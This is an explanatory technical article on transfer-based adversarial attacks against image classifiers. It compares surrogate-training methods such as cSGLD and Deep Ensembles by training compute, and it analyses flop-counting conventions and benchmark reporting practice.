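# Comparing transfer attacks when surrogate models differ in training compute

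## Transfer attacks and why surrogate training cost matters

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The model labels the original image correctly, and the change is spread across the pixels and usually too faint for a person to notice. Most methods for finding such a change use the model's gradient, which shows how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would affect the model's error. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training.

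Attackers often don't have the weights of the model they want to fool, called the target. A company that sells image classification over the internet, for instance, keeps its model's weights on its own servers. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on a surrogate, a second model for the same task whose weights are available, and submits them to the target. This can work because adversarial examples that fool one model have been observed to fool others as well. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured this tendency across pairs of different machine-learning techniques, then attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

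### Measuring success

The usual score is the transfer success rate, the share of crafted examples that the target gets wrong:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{target}}(x_i + \delta_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is an original image, $y_i$ its correct label and $\delta_i$ the perturbation crafted on the surrogate. The bracketed term is 1 when the target's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The set $A$ holds only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, instead defines the rate over all crafted examples. If those include images the target already got wrong, the rate can include errors the attack didn't cause. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 76.15% accuracy on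 the ImageNet photograph collection, so an attack that changed nothing would score almost 24% against it on the full test set.

Any wrong label counts as success in this formula, so the attack is untargeted. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder.

A success rate also means little without the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Under the L-infinity norm, the budget caps the change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely move. Wang and colleagues use 16/255, which is common in the field and four times as large as 4/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) questions the larger budget, because the choice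 of surrogate alone can produce high success rates under it, and uses a small budget for its main tests.

Transfer success also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Transfer is called same-architecture if the surrogate includes the target's network design, and cross-architecture otherwise. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) crafted examples on a single ResNet-50. These fooled another ResNet-50 on 48.03% of images, but fooled EfficientNet-B0, a compact network designed for mobile devices, on only 12.59%. Gubri and colleagues published the final version of this work in 2022, and it remains the best documented attempt to compare transfer success with training cost.

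### Crafting the example

The attack that supplies most of the numbers in this field is the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM. It starts from no perturbation, $\delta_0 = 0$, and repeats one step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{proj}_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x + \delta_t, y, \theta)\right)\right)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the surrogate with weights $\theta$ is about the image. Its gradient gives a direction for every pixel, and the sign function keeps only "up" or "down", so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection then pulls the result back inside the budget $\varepsilon$. With $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$, the perturbation cannot leave the budget, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out. Gubri and colleagues took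 50 steps of $\varepsilon/10$, enough to travel five times the budget, so they needed the projection to keep the perturbation within it.

Three related attacks appear alongside it in most results. FGSM takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. PGD (projected gradient descent) starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step follows a running accumulation of past gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) say in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that this stabilises the direction and helps the search escape poor local maxima.

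Dong and colleagues wanted to address the problem that a single step underfits the surrogate, while many steps overfit it. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how strong this overfitting is. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, an older and quite different network, on 54.6%. The iterative version, I-FGSM, raised the first figure to 99.6% but cut the second to 36.5%. Adding momentum raised the VGG-16 figure to 57.9%.

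### Why several models work better than one

The same overfitting explains why attackers use ensembles. A perturbation tuned to one network exploits that network's peculiarities as well as weaknesses that other networks share. If the perturbation must fool several networks at once, the peculiarities of any one network are less useful, so the attack tends to exploit weaknesses they share. When Wang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on four convolutional networks together instead of a ResNet-50 alone, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin, both of which are transformers.

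Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn this intuition into a statement about sampling. They treat the surrogates as $N$ draws from a distribution of trained networks. The attacker would like to maximise $L_P$, the expected loss over the whole distribution, but can only compute $L_E$, the average loss over the $N$ networks available. How far an example $z$ falls short of the most transferable example $z^*$ then has a simple bound:

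$$L_P(z^*) - L_P(z) \le 2 \sup_z \left|L_P(z) - L_E(z)\right|$$

Optimizing an adversarial example against several surrogates has the same structure as training a model, with the example in place of the model and the surrogates in place of the training data. Adding surrogates therefore helps for the same reason that adding data does. Yao and colleagues also derive a bound that tightens as the number of surrogates, $N$, grows and loosens when the surrogates' weights depend on one another, so ten near-identical networks help less than ten independent ones.

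Their experiments support the first half of this better than the second. In tests with small networks on three simple image datasets, using up to 18 surrogates in one attack, success against a separately trained ResNet-18 rose as the ensemble grew. The term in their theory for disagreement among the models was much smaller than the term for how badly the models did on average, by a factor of about a hundred on one dataset. The measured gains are therefore weak evidence of how much variety contributes through that term.

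Gubri and colleagues reach the same averaging from a Bayesian direction. Suppose the attacker knows the target's architecture, its training data and the main settings of its training, and lacks only the weights. Training is random: it starts from random weights and processes the data in random batches. From the attacker's side, then, the target is one draw from a distribution of networks that the same training could have produced, and the best perturbation is the one that does most damage on average over that distribution:

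$$\delta^* \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\left[\hat{p}(y \mid x + \delta, \theta)\right]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability a network assigns to the correct label and $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the distribution of weights given the training data $D$. Attacking one surrogate replaces this distribution with a single point, while attacking several replaces it with a sample. A Deep Ensemble, a set of networks trained independently from different random starts, draws that sample directly by repeating the target's training. Gubri and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions and with unlimited computing power, no surrogate could beat a Deep Ensemble in same-architecture transfer. They rely on the claim that ordinary training behaves roughly like Bayesian sampling, which they acknowledge is an empirical finding without a definitive proof.

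Because computing power is limited, the amount of compute needed for each useful sample matters in practice. Training every network in full is a compute-intensive way to get these samples.

### Three costs

An attacker can spend resources in three places, and papers often report only one of them or run them together.

The attacker trains the surrogate once, before attacking anything. Researchers measure training compute in epochs (full passes through the training data) or in floating-point operations.

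Crafting the examples takes computation for every image, usually measured in backward passes, each of which is one gradient computation through one network. Gubri and colleagues rotate through the surrogates, using one network at each step, so a 50-step I-FGSM attack takes 50 backward passes whether the ensemble has one member or fifteen. FGSM has only one step and cannot rotate, so the number of backward passes grows with the ensemble.

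Querying the target is the last of the three, and a pure transfer attack makes no queries. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) includes zero queries during crafting in its definition of the setting. Other attacks combine transfer with queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) plots the success of targeted attacks against the number of queries for ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates. The ensemble of four performed poorly against every target, but its success rate rose quickly as queries increased. Queries can evidently replace some surrogates, so success rates obtained with and without queries are not directly comparable.

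Extra compute can improve a transfer attack more when it goes into training surrogates than when it goes into crafting adversarial examples. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues attacked a single ResNet-50 surrogate with PGD, using five restarts and 250 backward passes, and reached a 53.79% success rate under the L-infinity norm. Plain I-FGSM on a single network reached 57.79% with 50 passes, so five times the crafting compute brought no improvement here. Adding a second network doubled the training compute and raised the I-FGSM success rate by more than 16 points, to 74.25%, still with 50 passes.

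Wang and colleagues ask future authors to report computational overhead, but they are concerned with the overhead of crafting, in attacks that evaluate many gradients per image. Training gets less attention. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) relates success to the number of surrogates, which measures training compute only if every surrogate took the same amount of compute to train. The number also doesn't measure surrogate quality. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that one well-trained surrogate can outperform an ensemble of poor ones.

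### Which surrogate is best?

One set of results from Gubri and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. The surrogates and the target are all ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, and the attack is I-FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 50 backward passes per image. One surrogate uses cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), which collects many sets of weights from one training run.

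| Surrogate | Training epochs | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 130 | 57.79% |
| cSGLD | 225 | 90.77% |
| Two independent networks | 260 | 74.25% |
| Five independent networks | 650 | 92.81% |

Attacks from five independent networks have the highest success rate, about two percentage points above the cSGLD surrogate, but training the networks takes nearly three times as much compute.

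The ranking reverses when training compute is roughly equal. The pair of independent networks is the closest match to cSGLD in compute, but it took 35 more epochs to train and its attack success was 16.5 points lower.

Another way to compare the methods is by how much training each needs to reach the same success rate. Reaching 90.77% takes between two and five independent networks, and closer to five; a later section calculates the exact equivalent. An attacker may also need a minimum success rate within a training limit. In the table, only cSGLD reaches at least 90% within 300 epochs, and no method reaches 92% within that limit.

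The cSGLD surrogate gives a gain of 33 points over the single network, but it used 1.7 times the compute. Adding a second ordinary network, with no new technique, gives half of that gain.

Each figure is an average over three attack runs, and the reported spread is below one point in every row, so the two-point lead of the five networks is probably not noise from the attack. The spread does not measure how much the figures would change if the surrogates were trained again. The 48.03% quoted earlier for same-architecture transfer is almost ten points lower than the figure for the single network in the table. It came from a single ResNet-50 trained for 135 epochs, five more than the network in the table, and the other listed training settings match. Chance in training or in the selection of test images may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a difference of a few points between two single-network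 baselines deserves little weight.

Method developers need to compare attacks at matched compute, because otherwise they cannot tell whether an improvement comes from their idea or from a longer training run. Evaluators, who test how well a deployed model withstands attack, have to estimate how strong an attack a given amount of compute allows. An evaluator who tested this ResNet-50 target with one surrogate network would find that it still classified 42% of the images correctly. An attacker who used another 95 epochs of training for cSGLD would reduce that to 9%.

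## Counting what a surrogate costs to train

The cost of training a surrogate depends on how many models it contains and how the attacker obtained them. Training every model from scratch costs the same amount each time. Other methods spend most of their compute on one long run and then collect further models for little extra. One formula covers both cases:

$$C(n) = F + n \cdot m$$

Here $C(n)$ is the training cost of a surrogate with $n$ models. The fixed cost $F$ is what the attacker pays before collecting any model, and $m$ is the cost of each model after that. Working out $F$ and $m$ for a published surrogate takes five steps:

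1. List every set of weights that the attack uses and trace each one to the training run that produced it. Include runs that only supplied a starting point for other runs.
2. For each run, note the architecture, the training data and the number of epochs. Note also whether the run computed gradients or only passed images forward through the network.
3. Put work that happens once into $F$, and work that repeats for each model into $m$.
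4. Multiply the schedule out and compare the result with the total that the paper reports.
5. Convert everything into one unit, and state what the total leaves out.

Multiplying out a training schedule can reveal mistakes. Gubri and colleagues describe their cSGLD run on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as ten cycles of ten epochs with four models per cycle, which would make 100 epochs and 40 models. Elsewhere they report 50 epochs and 20 models. Both figures fit five cycles, so "ten cycles" is probably a mistake, and anyone who copied it would double the training compute.

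The count includes all the compute used to train the weights, whoever ran it. Gubri and colleagues took the 15 ResNet-50 networks in their ImageNet ensemble from an earlier study by Ashukha and colleagues, but the 1,950 epochs of training still count. A later section covers whether an attacker may count existing weights as zero compute.

### Six ways to produce the models

Gubri and colleagues compared six methods for training surrogates, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Much of the difference between them is in how they set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

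Deep Ensemble has no fixed cost, because every network trains separately for 130 epochs. Fifteen networks therefore take 15 × 130 = 1,950 epochs.

Snapshot ensembles (SSE) take several models from a single training run. The learning rate starts high, falls smoothly over 45 epochs and then jumps back up. By the end of each cycle, the weights have settled in a low-loss region, and SSE saves a copy. The jump pushes the weights out of that region so that they can settle somewhere else in the next cycle. Each model takes one cycle to train, so 15 models take 15 × 45 = 675 epochs.

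cSGLD builds on SSE. On ImageNet, it uses the same 45-epoch cycles but adds random noise during the last three epochs of each cycle and saves a model after each of those epochs. Because of the noise, the saved models approximate samples from the distribution of possible weights, as the Bayesian argument for ensembles requires. The noise adds about 0.015% to the computation in each epoch. Five cycles produce 15 models in 5 × 45 = 225 epochs, an average of 15 epochs per model.

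The training compute for cSGLD rises in steps, however. The first model takes 43 epochs, the second and third take one more each, and the fourth takes another 43. For a run that always completes its cycles, $C(n) = 45\lceil n/3 \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, is more accurate than a straight line.

Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) starts from a network that has completed its 130 epochs of training. It relies on the finding that a path of low loss can connect two independently trained networks, which suggests that a trained network has many other good sets of weights nearby. FGE collects some of them by training in two-epoch cycles and saving one model per cycle. Training fifteen models this way takes 130 + 15 × 2 = 160 epochs, or 158 if the starting network counts as one of the fifteen.

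SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also begins with a finished network. It trains for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate, records the weights along the way and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. Each new model is a random draw from that distribution and needs no further training. However, ResNet-50's batch-normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network using averages measured on data, and the old averages don't suit the new weights. SWAG measures them again by passing a random 10% of the training images forward through each new model. Training takes 130 + 10 = 140 epochs however many models are drawn, and each model adds a tenth of an epoch of forward passes, without any gradients.

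Variational inference (VI) directly trains a distribution over weights, with a mean and a variance for each weight. The initial means come from a network trained for 130 epochs, and training the distribution takes another 45. The attacker can then draw any number of models without further training, so the total is 130 + 45 = 175 epochs whether the attacker draws one model or fifteen.

### How the ranking depends on the number of models

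The table below applies these schedules to surrogates of four sizes. It counts whole cycles for cSGLD and treats a forward-only pass over the data as a third of a training epoch, as explained later.

| Method | Fixed cost $F$ | Cost per model $m$ | 1 model | 3 models | 15 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | 0 | 130 | 130 | 390 | 1,950 | 6,500 |
| SSE | 0 | 45 | 45 | 135 | 675 | 2,250 |
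| cSGLD | 0 | 15 on average | 45 | 45 | 225 | 765 |
| VI | 175 | 0 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| FGE | 130 | 2 | 132 | 136 | 160 | 230 |
| SWAG | 140 | 0.1, forward only | 140 | 140.1 | 140.5 | 141.7 |

Some of these entries come from arithmetic rather than experiments. Gubri and colleagues stopped their ImageNet comparison of six methods at about 260 epochs, which is roughly the compute needed to train two independent networks and enough for only five or six SSE models. They also drew at most 50 models from SWAG, since their 50-step attacks would never use a fifty-first.

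At three models, cSGLD is far cheaper than anything else, and SSE, FGE and SWAG are within about five epochs of one another. At fifteen, SWAG is the cheapest, cSGLD is fourth and SSE costs almost five times as much as SWAG. Methods with a large $F$ and a small $m$ are a poor choice for a small surrogate and become attractive as it grows. The costs of two methods cross at

$$n = \frac{F_2 - F_1}{m_1 - m_2}$$

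For SSE and FGE this gives 130 / 43, or just over three models. SSE takes one epoch fewer than FGE for three models and 42 more for four. cSGLD needs the fewest epochs for up to nine models, which take three full cycles, or 135 epochs. A tenth model needs a fourth cycle, and from there SWAG takes fewer epochs. VI needs the most epochs to produce one model, but fewer than FGE from 23 models onwards.

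These crossing points change with the settings. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Gubri and colleagues ran cSGLD in cycles of 50 epochs with five models per cycle, so 15 models took 150 epochs. FGE took 160 epochs of preliminary training and then four epochs per model, or 220 epochs for 15 models. SWAG needed 300 epochs before its first draw, and VI needed 400. With 15 models, cSGLD therefore needs the least training of the six methods on CIFAR-10, but it ranks only fourth on ImageNet. A comparison of training compute has to include each method's schedule and number of models, because the method's name doesn't determine either.

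The training compute per model also doesn't measure how useful the model is. FGE and SWAG collect all their models around one trained network, while SSE and cSGLD move to a new region in each cycle. The success rates in the next section reflect this difference.

### Epochs, flops, GPU-hours and money

Epochs are the easiest unit to collect because papers usually report them. They work well when the architecture and training data stay the same, as they do in the table above.

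Epoch counts are misleading when comparing costs across architectures. EfficientNet-B0 needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic that ResNet-50 needs for each image, yet one pass through the training data counts as one epoch for both. Gubri and colleagues tested transfer to an unknown architecture by holding out one of five architectures as the target and training the other four for 135 epochs each. They list the cost of every test as 4 × 135 epochs, but the surrogate contained three large networks and one small one when they held out EfficientNet-B0, and two of each when they held out ResNet-50. The comparison between cSGLD and ordinary training is still fair within each test, because both used the same four architectures, but comparing costs between tests would not be fair.

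Epochs also conceal differences in the data. An ImageNet epoch covers 1,281,167 images, and a CIFAR-10 epoch covers 50,000 much smaller ones.

Counting floating-point operations, or flops, removes both problems because it measures the arithmetic itself. Large totals are usually given in exaflops, where one exaflop is $10^{18}$ operations. However, tools count flops differently. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and this multiply-add can count as one operation or two. Detectron2's *flop count*, a tool from an image-recognition library, counts it as one, and its documentation warns that a flop "is not a well-defined concept". Other tools count two, so their totals for the same network are about twice as high. DeepSpeed's *Flops Profiler* covers only the forward pass, the step from image to prediction, so its output leaves out most of the arithmetic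 of training.

Even a correct flop count does not measure how efficiently the hardware works, so two training runs with equal flops can take different amounts of time. One reason is that a GPU, the type of processor on which most networks train, spends part of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. In the developer discussion *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, one contributor notes that memory speed limits batch normalisation and some other operations. The contributor had sometimes seen a card with less arithmetic capacity run a ResNet faster than a card with more, though this is only one user's experience.

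Flops also don't measure how long training takes. The fifteen independent networks of the Deep Ensemble can train at once on fifteen machines and finish in the time of one 130-epoch run. The cycles of cSGLD must run in sequence, so on one such machine they take as long as 225 epochs. An attacker with enough hardware would have the Deep Ensemble ready first, even though it uses almost nine times as much compute.

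GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run, so they include time lost to slow memory and idle processors. They also depend on the GPU model, the software and the numerical precision. Gubri and colleagues trained on Tesla V100 cards and do not report GPU-hours. A lab repeating their training on newer cards would record fewer hours. GPU-hours are most useful when one lab measures every method on the same machines.

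Dollar cost is the natural measure for judging who could afford an attack, but it's a poor one for comparing methods because rental prices differ between providers and change over time, and someone who owns the hardware pays mainly for electricity. A newer method may appear cheaper only because the price of computing has fallen.

Researchers can also count passes through the network, which lets them compare training with crafting adversarial examples. Gubri (2023), in *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, calculates that 130 epochs on ImageNet require 166,551,710 forward and backward passes, while attacking the whole test set takes between 250,000 and 2,500,000. He concludes that training requires at least two orders of magnitude more computation than crafting, though his figures give a ratio between 67 and 666. At 50 passes per image, an attacker would have to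 craft about 3.3 million adversarial examples before crafting took as many passes as training one network.

For most comparisons, the best record is the number of epochs, the architecture, the image size and the number of training images. Readers can convert these into flops using whichever convention they prefer, but it is much harder to recover them from a total in exaflops.

### Tuning and discarded runs

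Finding good settings for a training method can cost more than the final surrogate. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues trained a separate cSGLD surrogate for each setting from one to ten models per cycle. Every run had five cycles. A cycle lasted 48 epochs at the lowest setting and one epoch longer for each additional model, so the ten runs add up to

$$5 \times (48 + 49 + \dots + 57) = 2{,}625 \text{ epochs}$$

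The cSGLD surrogate in their main CIFAR-10 results took 300 epochs to train, which is the figure they list. Including the ten runs would raise the total to 2,925 epochs, nearly as many as training ten independent networks.

Whether to count the compute used to search for training settings depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who reuses published settings doesn't repeat the search, so the relevant figure is the compute for the final run. Gubri and colleagues did this on ImageNet, where they took the cSGLD settings for ResNet-50 from earlier work. An attacker with a new dataset or architecture may have no settings to copy, and then the search is part of $F$. The search matters less if the attacker trains many surrogates with the same settings, because its compute is spread over all of them.

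The same rule has to apply to the baseline. A Deep Ensemble uses an ordinary training recipe, which other people have often tuned already, while cSGLD adds choices about cycle length, noise and the number of models per cycle. Counting only the new method's tuning would be unfair if the baseline also needed some, but counting neither favours the method that needed more.

The compute total should include discarded runs if discarding them improved the result. A researcher who trains five surrogates and keeps the one that transfers best should report the compute for all five, since the success rate depends on choosing among them. The total can omit a run lost to a power cut. If the training method itself sometimes fails, the failures raise the compute per usable model. For instance, if one run in ten fails at the end of training, each usable 130-epoch network takes 130 / 0.9, or about 144 epochs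 on average.

The clearest solution is to give two training compute totals, one for the final surrogate and one for everything the researchers ran to get it. Readers can then use the figure that fits their situation.

### Checking a published total

Gubri and colleagues put the training cost of their ImageNet cSGLD surrogate at 2.36 exaflops. Dividing by 225 epochs gives about 0.0105 exaflops per epoch, which a rough calculation can test. ResNet-50 performs about 4.1 billion multiply-adds to classify one image. Counting two operations for each and multiplying by the number of training images gives

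$$4.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 1.28 \times 10^6 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{16}$$

or 0.0105 exaflops. The two numbers agree almost exactly, but the calculation covers only the forward pass.

Training also needs a backward pass, in which each layer computes one gradient to update its weights and another to pass back to the previous layer. Each gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a full training step takes about three times as much as a forward pass. The earlier table therefore counted a forward-only pass as a third of an epoch. The blog post *Different ways of counting PyTorch model FLOPs (library compilation)* tests this rule on another network, whose forward pass takes 28.76 billion flops. Three times that is 86.28 billion, close to the total from a counter that covers both passes.

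Three ways of counting the same ResNet-50 training give very different totals:

| What the count includes | Per image | Per ImageNet epoch | 225 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, multiply-add as one operation | 4.1 billion | 0.0053 exaflops | 1.18 exaflops |
| Forward pass, multiply-add as two operations | 8.2 billion | 0.0105 exaflops | 2.36 exaflops |
| Forward and backward passes, multiply-add as two operations | 24.6 billion | 0.0315 exaflops | 7.09 exaflops |

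The published 2.36 exaflops matches the forward pass alone. Counting both passes with each multiply-add as one operation would give 3.54 exaflops, so that convention doesn't explain the figure either. The published total most likely leaves out the backward pass, which would put the training at about 7.1 exaflops. This is inferred from the arithmetic, because Gubri and colleagues state only that they measured flops with the profiler in PyTorch 1.9.0, the software library they used for training.

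The available evidence about the profiler is consistent with this reading. The forum post *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True* quotes documentation saying that the profiler applies formulas to matrix multiplication and two-dimensional convolution. In the post's test of version 2.5.1, the profiler recorded 2 billion flops for multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which is two per multiply-add. It recorded zero for several other operations, including division and square roots.

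Gubri and colleagues may have missed the backward pass because they profiled only a forward pass, or because they profiled full training steps with a tool that had no formula for the gradient of a convolution. A change to PyTorch that revised the profiler's formulas lists convolution, matrix multiplication, multiplication and addition. The gradient of a convolution runs as a separate operation, and without a formula it would count as zero. Convolutions do nearly all the arithmetic in ResNet-50, so the total would be close to that of a forward pass alone. According to the documentation of PyTorch's newer counter, *FlopCounterMode*, unsupported operations likewise add nothing unless they break down into supported ones. Neither explanation is confirmed. The measurement code used by Gubri and colleagues would settle this by showing whether the profiled steps included a backward pass.

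The undercount does not affect comparisons between runs of ordinary training. Five independent networks take 650 epochs and cSGLD takes 225, a ratio of 2.89. If every epoch takes three times the recorded compute, both totals triple and the ratio stays the same. The undercount does matter when absolute totals come from different tools. Comparing the 2.36 exaflops with a total from a tool that counts both the forward and backward passes would understate cSGLD's relative compute by a factor of three.

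Tools that count a training epoch as a single forward pass also distort comparisons with forward-only work. On CIFAR-10, SWAG trains for 300 epochs and then passes the whole training set forward once for every model it draws. Drawing 50 models therefore adds 50 forward passes, equivalent to about 17 training epochs, for a total of 317. Such a tool would count those passes as 50 epochs, for a total of 350, and overstate SWAG's compute relative to a Deep Ensemble by about 10%. On ImageNet, where each draw uses only 10% of the images, the error is about 2% for 50 models.

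The flops-per-epoch figure reveals a second problem, and this one affects a ratio. Gubri and colleagues claim in their abstract that cSGLD reaches a 94% success rate on ImageNet with 2.4 exaflops, while a Deep Ensemble needs 11.6. At 0.0105 exaflops per epoch, 11.6 exaflops is enough to train for about 1,100 epochs, or more than eight independent networks. But in their detailed results, five networks already reach 94.53% under the L2 norm, slightly above cSGLD, and training those five takes about 6.8 exaflops at the same rate per epoch.

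The 11.6 is probably 2.36 multiplied by 4.91, the number of independent networks that Gubri and colleagues estimate would match cSGLD in this test. That calculation counts 225 epochs for each network, the length of a cSGLD run, instead of the 130 that each network needs. With 130 epochs each, the total is 6.7 exaflops, which agrees with the compute ratio of 2.84 that they report for the same test. Gubri repeats the 11.6 in the abstract of his dissertation. Readers who rely on either abstract would conclude that cSGLD saves 80% of the training compute, but the detailed results support a saving of about 65%.

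## Plotting success rate against cumulative training compute

A compute curve plots a surrogate's transfer success rate (vertical axis) against its cumulative training compute (horizontal axis). Each successive point adds one more model to the surrogate. Researchers can compare two training methods by plotting their curves on the same axes, provided that nothing else differs between the methods.

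### What has to stay fixed

Every point on every curve must use the same images, the same target, the same norm and perturbation budget, the same attack, run for enough iterations, and the same attack compute. Any tuning has to use separate data.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* keeps only the images that every system under comparison classifies correctly, rather than all the images that the target classifies correctly. If this stricter rule also covers the models in a growing surrogate ensemble, each added model removes the images it misclassifies, so later points use a different set that is probably harder to attack. Choosing the images once, before plotting the first point, avoids this problem.

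The definition of success also has to match. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts a success whenever the target's answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong. This gives the same rate as the formula in the first section on images that the target classified correctly, but not on a full test set.

The choice of target can affect the success rate more than anything about the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tested LGV, an attack that obtains several surrogates by training a finished network further at a high learning rate. Its success rate was 87.39% against an ordinary target and 2.17% against a 2020 network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). An architecture's name doesn't fully identify a target either. Wang and colleagues warn that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a library of ready-made image models, were trained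 with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool than the old ones.

L-infinity perturbation budgets vary widely in the literature, from 2/255 to 16/255 in the experiments that Djilani and colleagues list behind ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that several attacks that try to disturb meaningful features of an image need a large budget to stay strong, so the ranking of two methods can depend on the budget.

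Iterative attacks should run until the success rate stops rising. If it is still rising when the attack stops, it partly measures how fast the attack progresses on that surrogate. Gubri and colleagues chose 50 iterations after checking that the success rate levelled off for I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

Tuning on the test images inflates the score of whichever method has more settings to tune. Gubri and colleagues avoided this when they adapted the Skip Gradient Method to CIFAR-10. The method weakens part of the gradient in networks with skip connections. To choose how much to weaken it, they tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on training images, picked 0.7, and used the test images only afterwards. They were less strict about the length of their cSGLD run. They chose six cycles for CIFAR-10 because success levelled off there in their comparison of training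 methods, and they don't mention using separate images for that choice. The effect is probably small, since nearby cycle counts score about the same.

Some researchers test adversarial examples as floating-point numbers, which can hold changes too fine for an ordinary image file. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. Whichever format researchers choose, they have to use it for every point on the curve.

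### Attacking one model per iteration

With the rotation described in the first section, a 50-step attack takes 50 backward passes regardless of ensemble size. Gubri and colleagues shuffle the models, then cycle through them in that order. A single network supplies all 50 gradients, while each member of a fifteen-model ensemble supplies three or four.

If the surrogate includes several architectures, the attack uses one model of each at every step and averages their gradients. With four architectures, 50 steps require 200 backward passes, again regardless of how many models each architecture has.

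Taking turns also limits the useful size of an ensemble to the number of steps, which matters for methods that produce each model with little compute. On CIFAR-10, 900 epochs of training are enough for 185 FGE models, and a 50-step attack would leave at least 135 of them unused. With 10 steps, which Wang and colleagues use for untargeted attacks, a third of a fifteen-model ensemble would go unused. Increasing the number of steps for every surrogate, including the single network, solves this problem.

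With single-step FGSM, rotation is impossible and the number of passes grows with the size of the ensemble. The table below gives the success rates that Gubri and colleagues measured on ImageNet with ResNet-50 surrogates, a ResNet-50 target and an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate | Training epochs | MI-FGSM passes | MI-FGSM success | FGSM passes | FGSM success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 130 | 50 | 63.70% | 1 | 44.55% |
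| cSGLD, 15 models | 225 | 50 | 93.61% | 15 | 67.17% |
| Two networks | 260 | 50 | 79.27% | 2 | 53.91% |
| Five networks | 650 | 50 | 95.32% | 5 | 65.53% |
| Fifteen networks | 1,950 | 50 | 99.19% | 15 | 76.57% |

Five independent networks beat cSGLD by 1.7 points under MI-FGSM but lose to it by 1.6 points under FGSM. In the FGSM comparison, cSGLD had three times as many backward passes, so its lead may come from better models, from averaging more gradients, or from both. The extra passes add almost nothing to the total compute, but because of them the FGSM columns don't isolate the effect of training. Running FGSM on only five of the fifteen cSGLD models would equalize the number of passes, but it would leave out the other ten models from that training run.

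### What happens when old attacks meet common settings

Developers of new attacks usually test them in their own code, on their own choice of models. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to tell how much real progress the field has made. They rebuilt 30 transfer attacks on one pipeline with separate stages for transforming the image, computing the gradient, choosing a direction and updating the pixels. Each attack has its own code only for the stages it modifies, so differences elsewhere in the code cannot affect the comparison.

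Wang and colleagues did the same for more than a hundred attacks. They used 1,000 images and, in most tests, a ResNet-50 surrogate. They tested the results on eight standard networks, including the surrogate itself, and on five defences. Several attacks failed to beat earlier methods. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using others from nearby points, has an average success rate of 52.7% across the thirteen systems. Wang and colleagues list attacks by publication date, and ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM have a lower average. Two of these, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 36.3% and 39.9%, close to the 38.3% of plain MI-FGSM.

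A similar pattern appears among attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient. DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies, has an average of 68.1%, and seven of the fifteen later attacks in its category score lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to missing baselines. Some developers had compared their image-transforming attacks with gradient-based ones, which are usually weaker, and not with the strongest competing attack in their own category.

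These averages include success against the surrogate, where nearly every attack scores close to 100%. Excluding the surrogate, so that the averages measure only transfer, lowers VMI-FGSM to 48.8% and MI-FGSM to 33.1% but barely changes the ranking.

The common settings fix the number of iterations but not the compute. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per iteration, while VMI-FGSM and many later attacks compute several. The benchmark doesn't report the total number of gradients, so part of the newer attacks' lead may come from computing more of them.

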